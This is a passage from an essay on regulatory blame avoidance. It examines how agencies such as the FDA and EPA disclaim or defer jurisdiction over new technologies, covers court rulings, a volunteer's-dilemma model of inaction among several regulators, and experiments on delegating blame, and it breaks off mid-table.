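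If the court was right, an FDA lawyer who had advised against claiming authority over the tests in the 1990s would have read the law correctly, though the lawyer might also have been glad to avoid the responsibility. An agency's legal argument therefore has to be judged separately from its motive. *Writing Definitions in Rewriting Nature*, a law review essay about the FDA, explains that statutory definitions can also miss a technology by accident if it did not exist when legislators wrote them.

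When an agency lacks the legal power to deal with a danger, a request to legislators for that power is fairly good evidence against blame avoidance, particularly if the agency keeps asking. Officials who were relieved by the gap would have no reason to ask. The absence of a request is harder to interpret, because an agency may badly want responsibility for a risk and still not ask. Tribe and Clement alleged that the FDA had acted alone on laboratory tests because it recognized that asking Congress would be futile. Asking would also have weakened the agency's claim that it already had the power.

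Researchers can also compare how an agency reads its statute in different cases. The FDA claimed authority over human cloning without naming a provision. If an agency with that record then read its statute as narrowly as possible for a more dangerous technology, the law alone would not explain the difference. A narrow statute is also a poor explanation when an agency gives up a power that courts have already confirmed. The agency may instead be short of money or following orders.

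#### Resources are short

If an agency avoids a risk because it lacks resources, it should accept the risk once it has enough money and specialists. If it refuses even when fully funded, it probably has another motive, which could as easily be the desire for autonomy that Wilson describes as fear of blame. When money is tight, officials trying to prevent the most harm would drop their least valuable work first. If they keep trivial but familiar tasks and drop a severe new risk, shortage of money is at best part of the explanation.

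Arguments about agencies' capacity need checking because people use them to support the policy they prefer. In *Nanotechnology Regulation*, Malloy (2011) examined the debate over regulating materials engineered at extremely small scales. Supporters of voluntary measures argued that agencies lacked the data, knowledge and resources for binding rules, so companies would have to take the lead. Malloy replied that this assumed regulation needed large amounts of data, and that regulation in practice was often less rigid than its critics described.

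Malloy studied commentators' arguments rather than regulators' decisions, so the article cannot show that any agency was avoiding nanotechnology. But it suggests that a lack of data should not automatically excuse an agency from acting, since data may be scarce partly because no regulator has demanded any. Waiting can also let a hazard become entrenched in commerce. Malloy says this happened with tetraethyl lead, once a common additive in petrol, while regulators pursued research and voluntary initiatives. Lawsuits may not make up for a lack of regulation, because an injured person has to prove both that a material can cause the disease and that it did so in their case. This is especially difficult when the disease takes years to appear.

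#### Ministers ordered restraint

Political direction is easiest to recognize when it comes as a written instruction. In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, issued a rescission letter on laboratory-developed tests. BioWorld's *Controversy over FDA regulation of lab-developed tests springs back to life* raised the question of whether the agency had any authority left after the letter. The FDA issued its final rule in 2024, under a different administration.

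If an agency follows political direction, its position should change when ministers change, even if nothing new is known about the danger. If it fears blame, it should respond more to warnings and publicity. The case of the laboratory tests looks more like political direction, though a new administration also brings new agency leaders with views of their own. The two explanations can also overlap. Officials may welcome an order to hold back because they can point to it after a disaster, and the ministers who issue it may be trying to keep a troublesome subject off the agenda.

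#### Industry prefers no regulator

Companies usually want less regulation, so industry influence and blame avoidance often both predict that an agency will refuse to regulate a new technology. The predictions differ when companies want a regulator, perhaps to reassure customers or keep out less careful competitors. An agency under industry influence should then claim the technology, while one that fears blame should remain reluctant. Financial regulators' statements on cryptocurrency may help compare the two explanations.

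Agencies sometimes claim a technology that companies want them to leave alone. A professional association for molecular pathology filed a complaint against the FDA, arguing that a new rule would impose burdensome and unnecessary regulation on its members (AMP, 2024). The FDA had issued the rule despite such objections, so industry influence did not decide its position in that case.

#### Reversal after a scandal

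Perhaps the most revealing case is an agency that says for years that it has no power over a product, then regulates it under the same, unchanged statute after deaths cause a scandal. Unless a court has changed the accepted reading of that statute, the law cannot have been the whole obstacle. Court rulings on an agency's claim that it lacks power can help establish whether it had that power all along.

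Other things often change after a disaster, though. Legislators may provide more money, and ministers may withdraw an earlier order. The disaster may also show that the product is more dangerous than anyone had realized, and then even officials who didn't care about their reputation would change course. The evidence for blame avoidance is therefore strongest when the scandal publicizes a danger already described in the agency's files and the agency's budget and instructions stay the same.

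### Refusals that leave no record

Claims are much easier to study than refusals. An agency that claims a technology usually has to tell people, so there will be a letter, a rule or a lawsuit. A refusal may be just a meeting that nobody follows up. All four of Maor's FDA cases ended in claims, so they can show what preceded a claim but not how often the same events led to no claim.

Refusals tend to become public when investigators open the files after a disaster. This introduces a different bias, because sensible decisions to leave a harmless product alone attract no inquiry, so too many of the known refusals are ones that ended badly. Someone who studied only claims might conclude that agencies are eager to expand, while inquiries alone might suggest that they routinely evade responsibility.

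A better study would begin with a list of new technologies and record how every plausible agency responded to each one, including when an agency did nothing. The Israeli banking research is a partial model. Maor and colleagues started with public opinions about the regulator and then checked whether it responded, so they could count silence as an outcome.

Deliberate silence may also leave evidence inside an agency. Maor points out in *Taking Stock* that maintaining silence requires central control of communications, guidelines on what staff may not discuss, and a way to enforce them. Internal records of these controls could help distinguish an agency that chose to avoid a risk from one that never noticed it. A lack of such records would prove less, since officials who are careful about blame are probably also careful about what they write down.

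## Declining jurisdiction in writing

Some refusals leave a record because a law or a public outcry forces the agency to answer in writing. The question may come from a campaign group petitioning for a rule, journalists covering a scandal, or a company about to sell something that fits none of the agency's categories. In the United States, anyone with an interest in the matter can petition a federal agency to make a rule. An agency that refuses normally has to give reasons, though some replies take years.

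Before replying, the agency's lawyers check whether the product fits the definitions in the statute and whether legislators had this kind of harm in mind. They also consider what the agency would have to do if it claimed jurisdiction over the product, because that can trigger duties the agency does not want, such as banning anything it cannot find safe.

The FDA's product definitions often leave its lawyers a choice in how to read them. *FDA Jurisdiction* (Grossman, Merrill and Hutt, 2007), which Hutt co-wrote after serving as the FDA's chief counsel, describes the definitions as "remarkably plastic". It says the agency has sometimes read them broadly to gain power and sometimes narrowly to avoid responsibility for products it did not want to regulate.

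### What each form commits the agency to

An agency that denies a petition on legal grounds publicly commits itself to a reading of its statute. It can change that reading later, but it will have to explain why, and opponents will quote the old one in court. The same is true when an agency responds to a scandal by citing a limit in its statute, as Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, did over the chatbot Grok. Citing other priorities commits an agency to much less, because it can take up the subject the following year without contradicting itself.

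Agencies can also exclude a product from a particular rule or guidance document, as US bank regulators did with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). An exclusion leaves open whether the agency has the authority to regulate the product. Officials can usually reverse an exclusion in guidance by reissuing the document, while changing a binding rule generally requires a new round of public comment.

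A narrow definition has wider effects because the same word usually applies to many products. The FDA regulates caffeine stimulant pills as drugs, but not soft drinks, even if the manufacturer advertises their caffeine content and energizing effect. Grossman and colleagues infer that the agency counts such drinks as food, which one part of the legal definition of a drug excludes. If the agency stopped counting them as food, it would also have to work out how the new reading applied to coffee.

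### The FDA and tobacco

For most of the twentieth century, the FDA said it had no authority over cigarettes unless a seller made health claims for them. Its statute covered products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and the agency judged intent mainly by what manufacturers claimed. When the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned it to regulate cigarettes in 1977, the FDA refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980. Smoking was a common cause of death, but the legal steps would have been much the same for a rare risk.

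In 1996 the FDA reversed its position on tobacco, although the statute had not changed. Under its commissioner, David Kessler, it had gathered evidence that tobacco companies knew nicotine was addictive and controlled how much of it smokers received. If they did, they intended nicotine to affect the body, whatever their advertisements claimed. The agency classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, then restricted how companies could sell and advertise them to young people. Because the new evidence bore directly on the legal test, the reversal does not necessarily show that the law was never the real obstacle, though a reversal under an unchanged statute can suggest that.

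The companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them, because it had found them unsafe. In the majority's view, Congress plainly had not wanted a ban, since it had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed people would go on buying tobacco. Congress had written those laws while the FDA was telling it that the agency had no jurisdiction, so the majority also treated the FDA's statements as evidence of what the law meant.

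Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, thirteen years after the agency had claimed it, and forbade it to ban cigarettes outright.

The FDA had already won an earlier claim of jurisdiction. In 1969 the Supreme Court let it treat a laboratory disc, which doctors used to choose the right antibiotic, as a drug. If the disc had been a device, its maker could have sold it without testing it first, and the justices thought a broad reading of the law suited its purpose of protecting public health. They may have been less troubled by this claim because far less was at stake than with the tobacco industry.

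### The EPA and greenhouse gases

Three years after the tobacco decision, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to help justify disclaiming authority over greenhouse gases from new cars. Campaign groups had petitioned the agency in 1999 to limit these emissions. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that its head judges to contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1998 the agency's general counsel had concluded that the Act covered carbon dioxide. A later general counsel, serving a different president, withdrew that opinion in 2003, and EPA denied the petition.

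*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a legal analysis from Harvard, sets out EPA's reasons. The agency argued that the Act dealt with local air pollution, not global climate change, so greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants". It cited *Brown & Williamson* to argue that Congress was unlikely to have given an agency such a large decision. EPA added that even if it had the power to regulate, doing so would not be "effective or appropriate" at the time, because the science was still developing and it preferred other ways of cutting emissions.

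In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected both EPA's legal argument and its fallback, again by five votes to four. It called the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant "sweeping" and "unambiguous". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, noted that regulating car emissions would not lead to a ban, whereas regulating cigarettes might have, and that EPA, unlike the FDA, had never disavowed the power before this dispute.

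The Court did not order EPA to regulate. The agency could still refuse if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. Scientific uncertainty would justify refusal only if it was too great for EPA to make a reasoned judgment. But EPA could not refuse because it preferred voluntary programmes, worried about negotiations with other countries, or thought car standards were a piecemeal approach. Those concerns might be sensible, but they had no bearing on whether the gases were dangerous, which was the question Congress had asked.

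Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) defended EPA's refusal. Scalia argued that the Clean Air Act limited what the agency could consider when it judged the danger, but not its reasons for postponing that judgment. Agencies do need to choose which problems to examine first, but Scalia's reading would let them postpone an awkward finding indefinitely. In December 2009, under another new president and ten years after the petition, EPA found that greenhouse gases were dangerous.

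### Why inaction is harder to challenge

EPA's opponents benefited from having a formal denial to challenge, because courts are usually reluctant to review a decision to do nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA replied that its jurisdiction was unclear and that it would not act even if it had jurisdiction. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Such decisions depend on how best to use limited staff and money, which the agency knows better than a judge does. An agency that does nothing also coerces no one and leaves no action for a court to examine.

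Congress can overcome this presumption by writing a clear duty into a statute. The Court also left open whether judges could review a refusal based solely on the agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction, or a policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its responsibilities. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Court held that judges can review an agency's denial of a petition for a rule, because such denials are rarer than decisions not to enforce and more often involve a question of law. That review is highly deferential.

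If a disaster follows, newspapers will probably blame a reluctant agency less for having said "We have no power" than "We have other priorities," because the agency will look unable rather than unwilling to help. But the first answer is riskier in court, because whether an agency has power is a legal question, which judges feel qualified to decide. EPA gave versions of both answers in 2003.

Companies can also sue more easily than the people a rule would protect. A company facing a new rule can point to the cost of compliance. People whom a rule would have protected must show that the agency's inaction injured them and that a court order would help, which is difficult if the harm is rare and has not happened yet. Even in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where the state was already losing coastal land, the agency argued that limits on American cars would not remedy the injury. The justices answered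 that agencies "whittle away" at massive problems over time. Still, a lawyer advising an agency will expect it to end up in court far more often for claiming too much power than for claiming too little.

### The end of *Chevron* deference

The *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, used to make it less risky for agencies to claim broad jurisdiction. Judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide a statute's "single, best meaning" themselves.

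Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, whether that reading is broad or narrow. Broad readings have probably lost more, because companies challenge them in court. The Texas court that set aside the FDA's rule on laboratory tests in 2025 relied on *Loper Bright*. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs "clear congressional authorization" to use an unfamiliar power of great economic and political significance. This test is hard to meet when the technology is newer than the statute.

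Narrow readings may also last longer than they did under *Chevron*, when a new administration could often replace one reasonable reading with another. If a court now agrees that a narrow reading is the best one, later officials will be bound by it until Congress changes the statute. People who want an agency to act can benefit in the same way if they persuade a court that the broad reading is best. Congress can still give an agency explicit discretion, in which case judges check only that the agency stayed within its limits.

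### EPA's second disclaimer

On 12 February 2026, EPA withdrew its 2009 endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA's web page on the rule, says the agency did so because "the best reading" of the Clean Air Act gives it no power over these emissions. Kranz and colleagues think EPA chose this approach to stop a future administration from regulating the emissions.

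Several of EPA's arguments date from 2003, including its claim that the Clean Air Act allows it to regulate only pollution with local or regional effects. To get around the Supreme Court's 2007 decision, it argued that the Court had interpreted only the Act's general definition of a pollutant, not the section on vehicles, although the case was about that section. It also argued that emissions from American vehicles were too small to matter. Its modelling put their effect by 2100 at 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea-level rise. Almost any regulator could use that argument to avoid regulating almost any single source of a global problem. EPA had also disputed the climate science in its 2025 proposal but dropped that argument from the final rule.

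Harvard EELP, a law school programme that tracks the rule, lists lawsuits by health groups, young people, an electric vehicle association and 24 states. The lawsuits have moved slowly. The blog Watts Up With That?, which is sceptical of climate regulation, complained in mid-August that the appeals court had still not scheduled briefs on the main legal questions (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026).

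The disclaimer has complicated the government's position in another case. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies over the costs of climate change, and the Supreme Court heard the companies' attempt to stop the lawsuit on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed. The Justice Department sided with the companies, arguing that state courts would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator", only months after EPA had denied having any such role over vehicles. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) suggests that the administration might be delaying a similar repeal for power plants to avoid weakening this argument.

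Companies can benefit from a regulator's authority even if the regulator makes little use of it. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked federal common-law claims seeking limits on power-plant emissions because Congress had given that job to EPA. According to Kranz and colleagues, industry largely did not ask EPA to withdraw its finding, and many of those who commented worried about lawsuits and state action. EPA has tried to preserve some of this protection. *Climate Change and State Authority*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, quotes EPA's position that federal law still prevents states from setting their own vehicle emission standards. If courts accept both this position and EPA's view that it lacks authority itself, neither EPA nor most states could limit greenhouse gases from new cars.

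EPA changed its view of its powers in 2003, 2009 and 2026, each time after the presidency had passed to the other party, which suggests political direction. A change of party was not sufficient, however, since the first Trump administration left the 2009 finding in place. Blame avoidance explains little of this, because EPA openly sought credit for the 2026 repeal, advertising it as "the single largest deregulatory action in U.S. history" and saying it would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. Industry pressure does not fit well either.

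### The case for refusing

The strongest argument for disclaiming jurisdiction is that an agency has only the powers legislators gave it. If it regulates beyond them, it imposes costs and penalties that no elected body approved, which is unlawful however real the danger. If officials are allowed to stretch one statute to restrict cigarettes, they could stretch another for a worse purpose. This argument applies particularly to new technologies.

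Claiming too much jurisdiction can also waste time. The FDA spent years defending a tobacco rule that the Supreme Court then struck down. Legislators may see no need to act while an agency appears to be in charge of a danger. If the agency honestly declines jurisdiction, they learn that nobody is in charge and can decide who should have authority and how much, as Congress did when it let the FDA regulate cigarettes but not ban them.

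Declining jurisdiction in writing only works if legislators respond. Congress took nine years to act after *Brown & Williamson*, and it never answered EPA's 2003 refusal with a law expressly giving the agency power over greenhouse gases from cars. An early refusal lets legislators plan around it. EPA's 2026 disclaimer came 17 years after its finding, and by then Congress had designed a charge on methane from oil and gas companies that depended on EPA regulating methane under the Clean Air Act. A refusal is also more useful when the agency describes the danger and asks for the power it lacks. In 2026 EPA instead argued that regulating the emissions would be futile.

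## Waiting for another body to act

A regulator can avoid owning a risk by deferring to another body, without denying that it has the power to act. Deferring commits it to less than a written refusal does and usually leaves a court with no decision to review. Regulators in the United States often have this option, since the average law there gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

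Waiting for another body to act can be sensible, partly because two sets of rules for one product may contradict each other. But if the other body is also waiting, neither addresses the risk.

### How agencies defer

Agencies that share a field can agree that one of them will take the lead. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes how EPA and the US Department of Energy did this in 2009 for two energy efficiency programmes over which both had authority. EPA took charge of Energy Star labels for appliances, the Energy Department took charge of a similar programme for buildings, and a joint board of senior officials oversaw both. A government can also choose the lead agency, as Britain does when it names a lead department for a type of emergency.

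The two agencies recorded their agreement in a memorandum of understanding, which resembles a contract but which courts generally cannot enforce or review. Agencies also use these memoranda to share information and coordinate approvals. In a 1954 memorandum, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that only one of them would take action against a company over its prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise. This spares the company from fighting two cases, but it could lead each agency to assume that the other is handling the problem.

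Freeman and Rossi note that most memoranda between agencies are short, often under ten pages, and that no central database collects them. Many outdated ones remain in force. An agreement that predates a new technology may therefore leave neither agency responsible for it, and officials may not notice until they look up who was supposed to be in charge.

An agency can also refer a warning or case to another body. The official who forwards it can then show that they did something, and the recipient becomes answerable for it. Whether the referral reduces the danger depends on what the recipient must do next. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, an interagency committee recommends chemicals for EPA to examine, and EPA must either act or publish its reasons for not acting. Without a duty like this, a referral can go unread while the sender considers the matter closed.

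Some regulators wait for a standards body, typically a committee of engineers and other specialists, to agree on how to build or test a product. Regulators have good reason to want a reliable test before writing a rule that depends on one. But these committees often include manufacturers and work by consensus, which can take years, and they have no general duty to protect the public in the meantime.

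Waiting for the legislature makes sense if no agency has the necessary powers, though legislators may be waiting for a regulator. An agency waiting in good faith can set a date to reconsider and explain what it will do if nobody has acted by then. If it sets no date, it may be avoiding the risk, or it may have more urgent work.

### How several regulators can leave a gap

In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) explains that legislators dividing up a field choose whether to give authority to one agency or several, and whether that authority covers the whole field or only part of it. Two agencies' jurisdictions overlap when both have authority over the same matter, and Gersen uses the term underlap for when neither does. Suppose one agency regulates a device's radio signals and another regulates its battery. Both could have authority over a signal that makes the battery overheat, but a software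 fault might fall outside the authority of either.

It is often unclear whether one, two or no agencies have authority. With a new technology, the same vague statutory wording can lead two agencies to claim authority if both read their statutes broadly, or leave nobody in charge if both read them narrowly. Gersen cites the FDA's old position on tobacco and the EPA's on greenhouse gases as examples of agencies claiming less power than they might have had.

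A risk can also go unregulated when several agencies clearly have authority over it. Buzbee, an American law professor, called this problem the "regulatory commons" in 2003. In the tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. Regulators who share a problem tend to neglect it. Buzbee argues that each regulator sees little credit to be won, cannot control the others, and may find that their actions make its own rules ineffective. The public is also unlikely to blame any one regulator for failing to act.

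In the earlier model of an agency's choice, sharing a risk with other bodies lowers L0, the blame an agency bears for a disaster if it did not own the risk. Sharing may also limit how much the agency can reduce the chance of disaster, since its rules may not work without help from the other bodies. Yet if the agency takes ownership of the risk, it still becomes the obvious body to blame.

Five federal agencies had different roles in American financial regulation, and a single bank or financial product could come under several of them. Freeman and Rossi report that critics considered the system duplicative but also inadequate, because it left some nonbank financial institutions unregulated.

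### The volunteer's dilemma

A simple game shows why adding agencies may not make action more likely. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed situations in which one volunteer can benefit a whole group. Suppose n identical agencies could each deal with a risk. If at least one acts, every agency gains b, perhaps because a disaster would damage them all. Any agency that acts also loses c, which is smaller than b. Each decides without knowing what the others will do.

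An agency that expects nobody else to act should act itself, because b − c is better than nothing. If it expects someone else to act, it should wait, because it then gets b without losing c. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing to cooperate is the better choice whatever the other player does.

The agencies would do well if exactly one of them acted, but identical agencies that cannot communicate have no way of choosing which. The remaining solution is for each to act with the same probability, set so that none could gain by behaving differently. Let q be the probability that an agency waits. All of the other n − 1 agencies then wait with probability q^(n−1), and the average payoffs are

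acting: b − c

waiting: b × (1 − q^(n−1))

An agency will leave its choice to chance only if these are equal, which means that q^(n−1) = c/b. Therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The risk goes unaddressed if all n agencies wait, which happens with probability q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If acting costs half as much as the benefit, so that c/b is 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts |
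|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 13 | 6% | 47% |

The result for a single agency follows from b being larger than c. If 13 agencies were each as willing to act as one of a pair, the chance that all of them would wait would be about 1 in 8,000. But each agency relies on the others so much that adding agencies makes failure more likely. The first few additions account for most of the increase, and the chance of failure never rises above 50 per cent, however many are added. Thirteen is a realistic number because Britain has at least that many regulators with remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

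The ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) matters more than the number of agencies. With 13 agencies, the chance that nobody acts is 8 per cent if c/b is 0.1 and 89 per cent if it is 0.9. This makes inaction more likely for rare, severe risks, because b is the benefit to an agency, not to the public. An agency that expects little credit for prevention, and only a share of the blame for a disaster, has a small b even if thousands of lives are at stake. If b is less than c, no agency will act, even one with sole responsibility.

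### How real agencies differ from the model

Real agencies can talk to each other and agree on who will act. Those that do may still argue about who should take on the burden, but they no longer have to guess whether another agency will act.

Agencies also differ in expertise, and the model represents this badly. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* reports Diekmann's later result that when costs differ and everyone's choice is left to chance, players with higher costs volunteer more often. This happens because each agency's probability of waiting must leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting, and so depends on the other's cost. If acting costs an expert agency 0.2 of the benefit and an inexpert one 0.8, then in this solution the expert agency waits 80 per cent of the time and the inexpert one 20 per cent.

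Real agencies are unlikely to behave like that. Everyone would probably expect the expert agency to act, and that agency would know this. A risk is therefore less likely to be neglected when one agency is the obvious choice to handle it, but a new technology may not have such an agency.

A president or minister can also order an agency to act. Freeman and Rossi think a central coordinator is necessary when agencies are in serious conflict, or are unwilling or unable to cooperate. But independent agencies are harder to command, and someone at the centre has to notice the risk first.

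A regulator that waits for another agency may also be wrong to assume that one agency's action is enough, because sometimes several have to act together. For example, a company may need approval from several federal agencies to build a power line on public land, and any of them can block the project. If a safety measure needs the same kind of agreement, one willing agency cannot put it in place alone.

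Even in the laboratory, people do not follow the model closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had participants play the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100 people. Higher costs reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as groups grew. *Let George Do It* adds that large social groups that have overcome this kind of free-riding are easy to find. The percentages in the table are therefore poor forecasts of what 13 regulators would do. The model is more useful for explaining how a risk can go unaddressed even though every agency would prefer that someone deal with it.

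### Why agencies fail to coordinate

Agencies often fail to talk to each other, even when doing so could solve the problem. Bach and Wegrich, who edited *The Blind Spots of Public Bureaucracy and the Politics of Non-Coordination* (2019), look for the explanation in how organisations direct their attention. In a summary of the book written with Martin Lodge for the magazine *Risk & Regulation*, they distinguish four kinds of bias.

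Bureaucratic politics is the only one of these biases that involves deliberate avoidance. Organisations want autonomy, stable resources and popularity, so they fight over attractive work and deny responsibility for unpopular work. In selective perception, staff concentrate on their own unit's goals because their superiors reward them for it. An organisation has a blind spot when it does not know that it is missing something, often because one profession dominates it. The fourth bias, which the editors call an Achilles' heel, comes from the organisation's structure. In a steep hierarchy, for instance, a warning may become distorted as it passes up the ranks.

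These differences affect the remedy. A meeting between two agencies may resolve a dispute over who should act, but it will not help with a danger that neither has noticed. For blind spots, the three suggest procedures such as impact assessments, which should make officials look at what they would otherwise miss. For selective perception, they suggest teams from several disciplines and panels that challenge officials' thinking. They warn that all these measures have biases of their own and that officials can comply with a required procedure without changing what they do.

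Bach, Wegrich and Lodge also found underlap to be much more common than overlap, though their magazine article gives no count of either, and unclaimed problems are difficult to count in any case. Freeman and Rossi see overlapping and fragmented authority in virtually every area of American regulation. Both accounts can be true of the same risk, because Freeman and Rossi describe powers that legislators have handed out, while Bach, Wegrich and Lodge describe issues that no organisation seems interested in taking up.

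The coordination tools that Freeman and Rossi describe are better suited to agencies that want to act than to agencies that are waiting. American law contains many provisions for consultation, ranging from a statement that EPA "may consult" other agencies before registering a pesticide to requirements that an agency get another's consent before going ahead. Even mandatory consultation can come too late. The agency responsible for offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had apparently made its decisions before the federal ocean agency raised environmental concerns.

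Most of these duties to consult begin only when an agency proposes to do something, so they don't apply to a risk that every agency leaves alone. The chemicals committee is a useful exception because it can raise a subject that EPA has not. Legislators could create more arrangements like it, but Freeman and Rossi point out that divided authority can suit legislators because it helps them claim credit and spread blame.

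### Backup and rivalry

Overlap can also make a failure less likely. Gersen compares it with putting both seat belts and airbags in a car. If two agencies each had a 10 per cent chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 1 per cent of the time. In practice, their mistakes may be related because they rely on the same company's data or hire people with the same training. An agency can also become less careful because it knows another is watching.

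In Michael Ting's model, which Gersen summarises, the effect of duplication depends on the agencies' own preferences. When these are far from the legislature's, duplication brings policy closer to what the legislature wants. When the agencies already share the legislature's aims, duplication can make matters worse, because each agency leaves the work to the other and a gap can result.

Rivalry can counteract free-riding if legislators reward the agency that develops more expertise, for example with a larger budget or sole authority over the field. They might even deliberately leave the boundary between two agencies vague so that both compete for the field. Maor's study of the FDA suggests that an agency can be prompted to claim authority over a technology when a rival moves to regulate it. But if neither agency wants the responsibility, each can use the vague boundary as an excuse not to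 act.

Overlap can also make it harder for companies to escape supervision. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that people confuse overlap with a lack of coordination, although agencies with separate powers may coordinate closely and those with shared powers may not. In their view, more overlap might have stopped American financial firms from choosing the weakest regulator. Overlap also means that an interest group has to win over several agencies instead of one.

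On the other hand, people find it easier to hold an agency to account when they know that the job belongs to it alone. In 1991, when two bodies disagreed about the meaning of a workplace safety law, the Supreme Court presumed that Congress had given only one of them the power to interpret it. Gersen suggests accountability as one possible justification for this presumption, but objects that it makes it harder for Congress to control agencies by having them compete.

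Overlap is most likely to help when at least one agency wants the work and legislators can see which agency is doing it well. Legislators can see this in food inspection, because food poisoning outbreaks are frequent enough to show where supervision is weak. If a disaster has never happened, an agency that has worked hard to prevent it will have the same record as one that has done nothing. Legislators then have little basis for rewarding either, and they may not discover that an agency has left the work to others until the disaster comes.

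## Expert committees and arm's-length agencies as protection from blame

Besides deferring to existing bodies, officials can set up an expert committee or arm's-length agency, or consult one before a difficult decision. Such a body is a blame shield if it draws blame that would otherwise have reached the officials. Machiavelli recommended something similar when he advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and grant favours themselves.

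The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that legislators who give an agency a broad mandate disguise their own responsibility for its decisions, so the agency shields them from blame. The agency may in turn look to its scientific advisers for the same protection.

### Who decides and who appears to decide

When ministers hand a task such as licensing to an independent agency, the agency decides whether to grant each licence and announces the result, so the public will probably blame it first if a licence proves to be a mistake. But ministers still appoint the agency's head and set its budget, so critics can accuse them of choosing the wrong person or providing too little money, and the agency's head may join in the criticism.

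An agency that consults an expert committee still makes the decision itself. If it follows the committee's recommendation, the experts may appear to have decided, although the agency remains legally responsible. If it rejects the recommendation, it is more exposed to blame than if it had never asked. The same is true when an agency consults a technical body without regulatory powers, as many AI security institutes are, even if that body has a large permanent staff.

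Most experiments on blame shields test delegation rather than advice, so they apply more directly to agencies than to committees.

### Delegating an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people escape punishment for an unfair choice by having someone else make it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. One player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a partner and 1 each to the other two. That player could also hand the choice to the partner, who could not refuse. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher treated these penalties as a measure of responsibility.

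First players who chose the unequal split themselves received an average penalty of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the partner chose it, their average penalty fell to 1.31, while the partner's was 3.96. The threat of punishment also made delegation much more common: 56 per cent of 36 first players delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17 per cent of 35 when they could not. First players who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the equal split and 4.73 for those who chose the unequal one.

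In a ten-round version of the game, penalties for delegating did not rise as players gained experience. Delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

Delegating gave only partial protection. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people assign responsibility according to how much each player's move raises the probability of the unfair outcome. Delegating barely raised it, since the unequal split occurred in 39 per cent of all groups and in 40 per cent of those where the first player delegated. Yet delegators received about a quarter of the penalty that fell on the pair. Players may have misjudged the odds, or thought that someone who could have guaranteed a fair result should have done so. Delegating to a computerised die gave less protection than delegating to a person, though it still reduced the penalty to 2.98 points, from 4.64 for choosing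 the unequal split directly.

The partner in this experiment brought no expertise and gained as much from the unfair split as the delegator did. People may judge a regulator differently, because it is supposed to know more than the minister and to have no money at stake. The partner was also free to choose, whereas ministers may keep some control over an agency they call independent. An experiment by Lucas Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher summarise, suggests that such control need not remove the protection from blame. Players were punished less for acting through an intermediary even when they had left the intermediary nothing to share.

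Delegating only the announcement of a decision seems to give less protection from blame than delegating the decision itself. In an experiment by Garofalo and Rott, reported in *Shifting Blame?*, recipients punished both the spokesperson who announced an unfair decision and the person who made it.

### Blame for badly kept streets

Public services provide a more realistic test, though the failures are usually mundane. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) showed photographs of dangerously worn streets in an imaginary town to four groups of 250 people in England. They then told three of the groups, but not the fourth, who managed the repairs. Everyone rated how much the local politicians were to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

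| What participants read about street repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed them | 75.4 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
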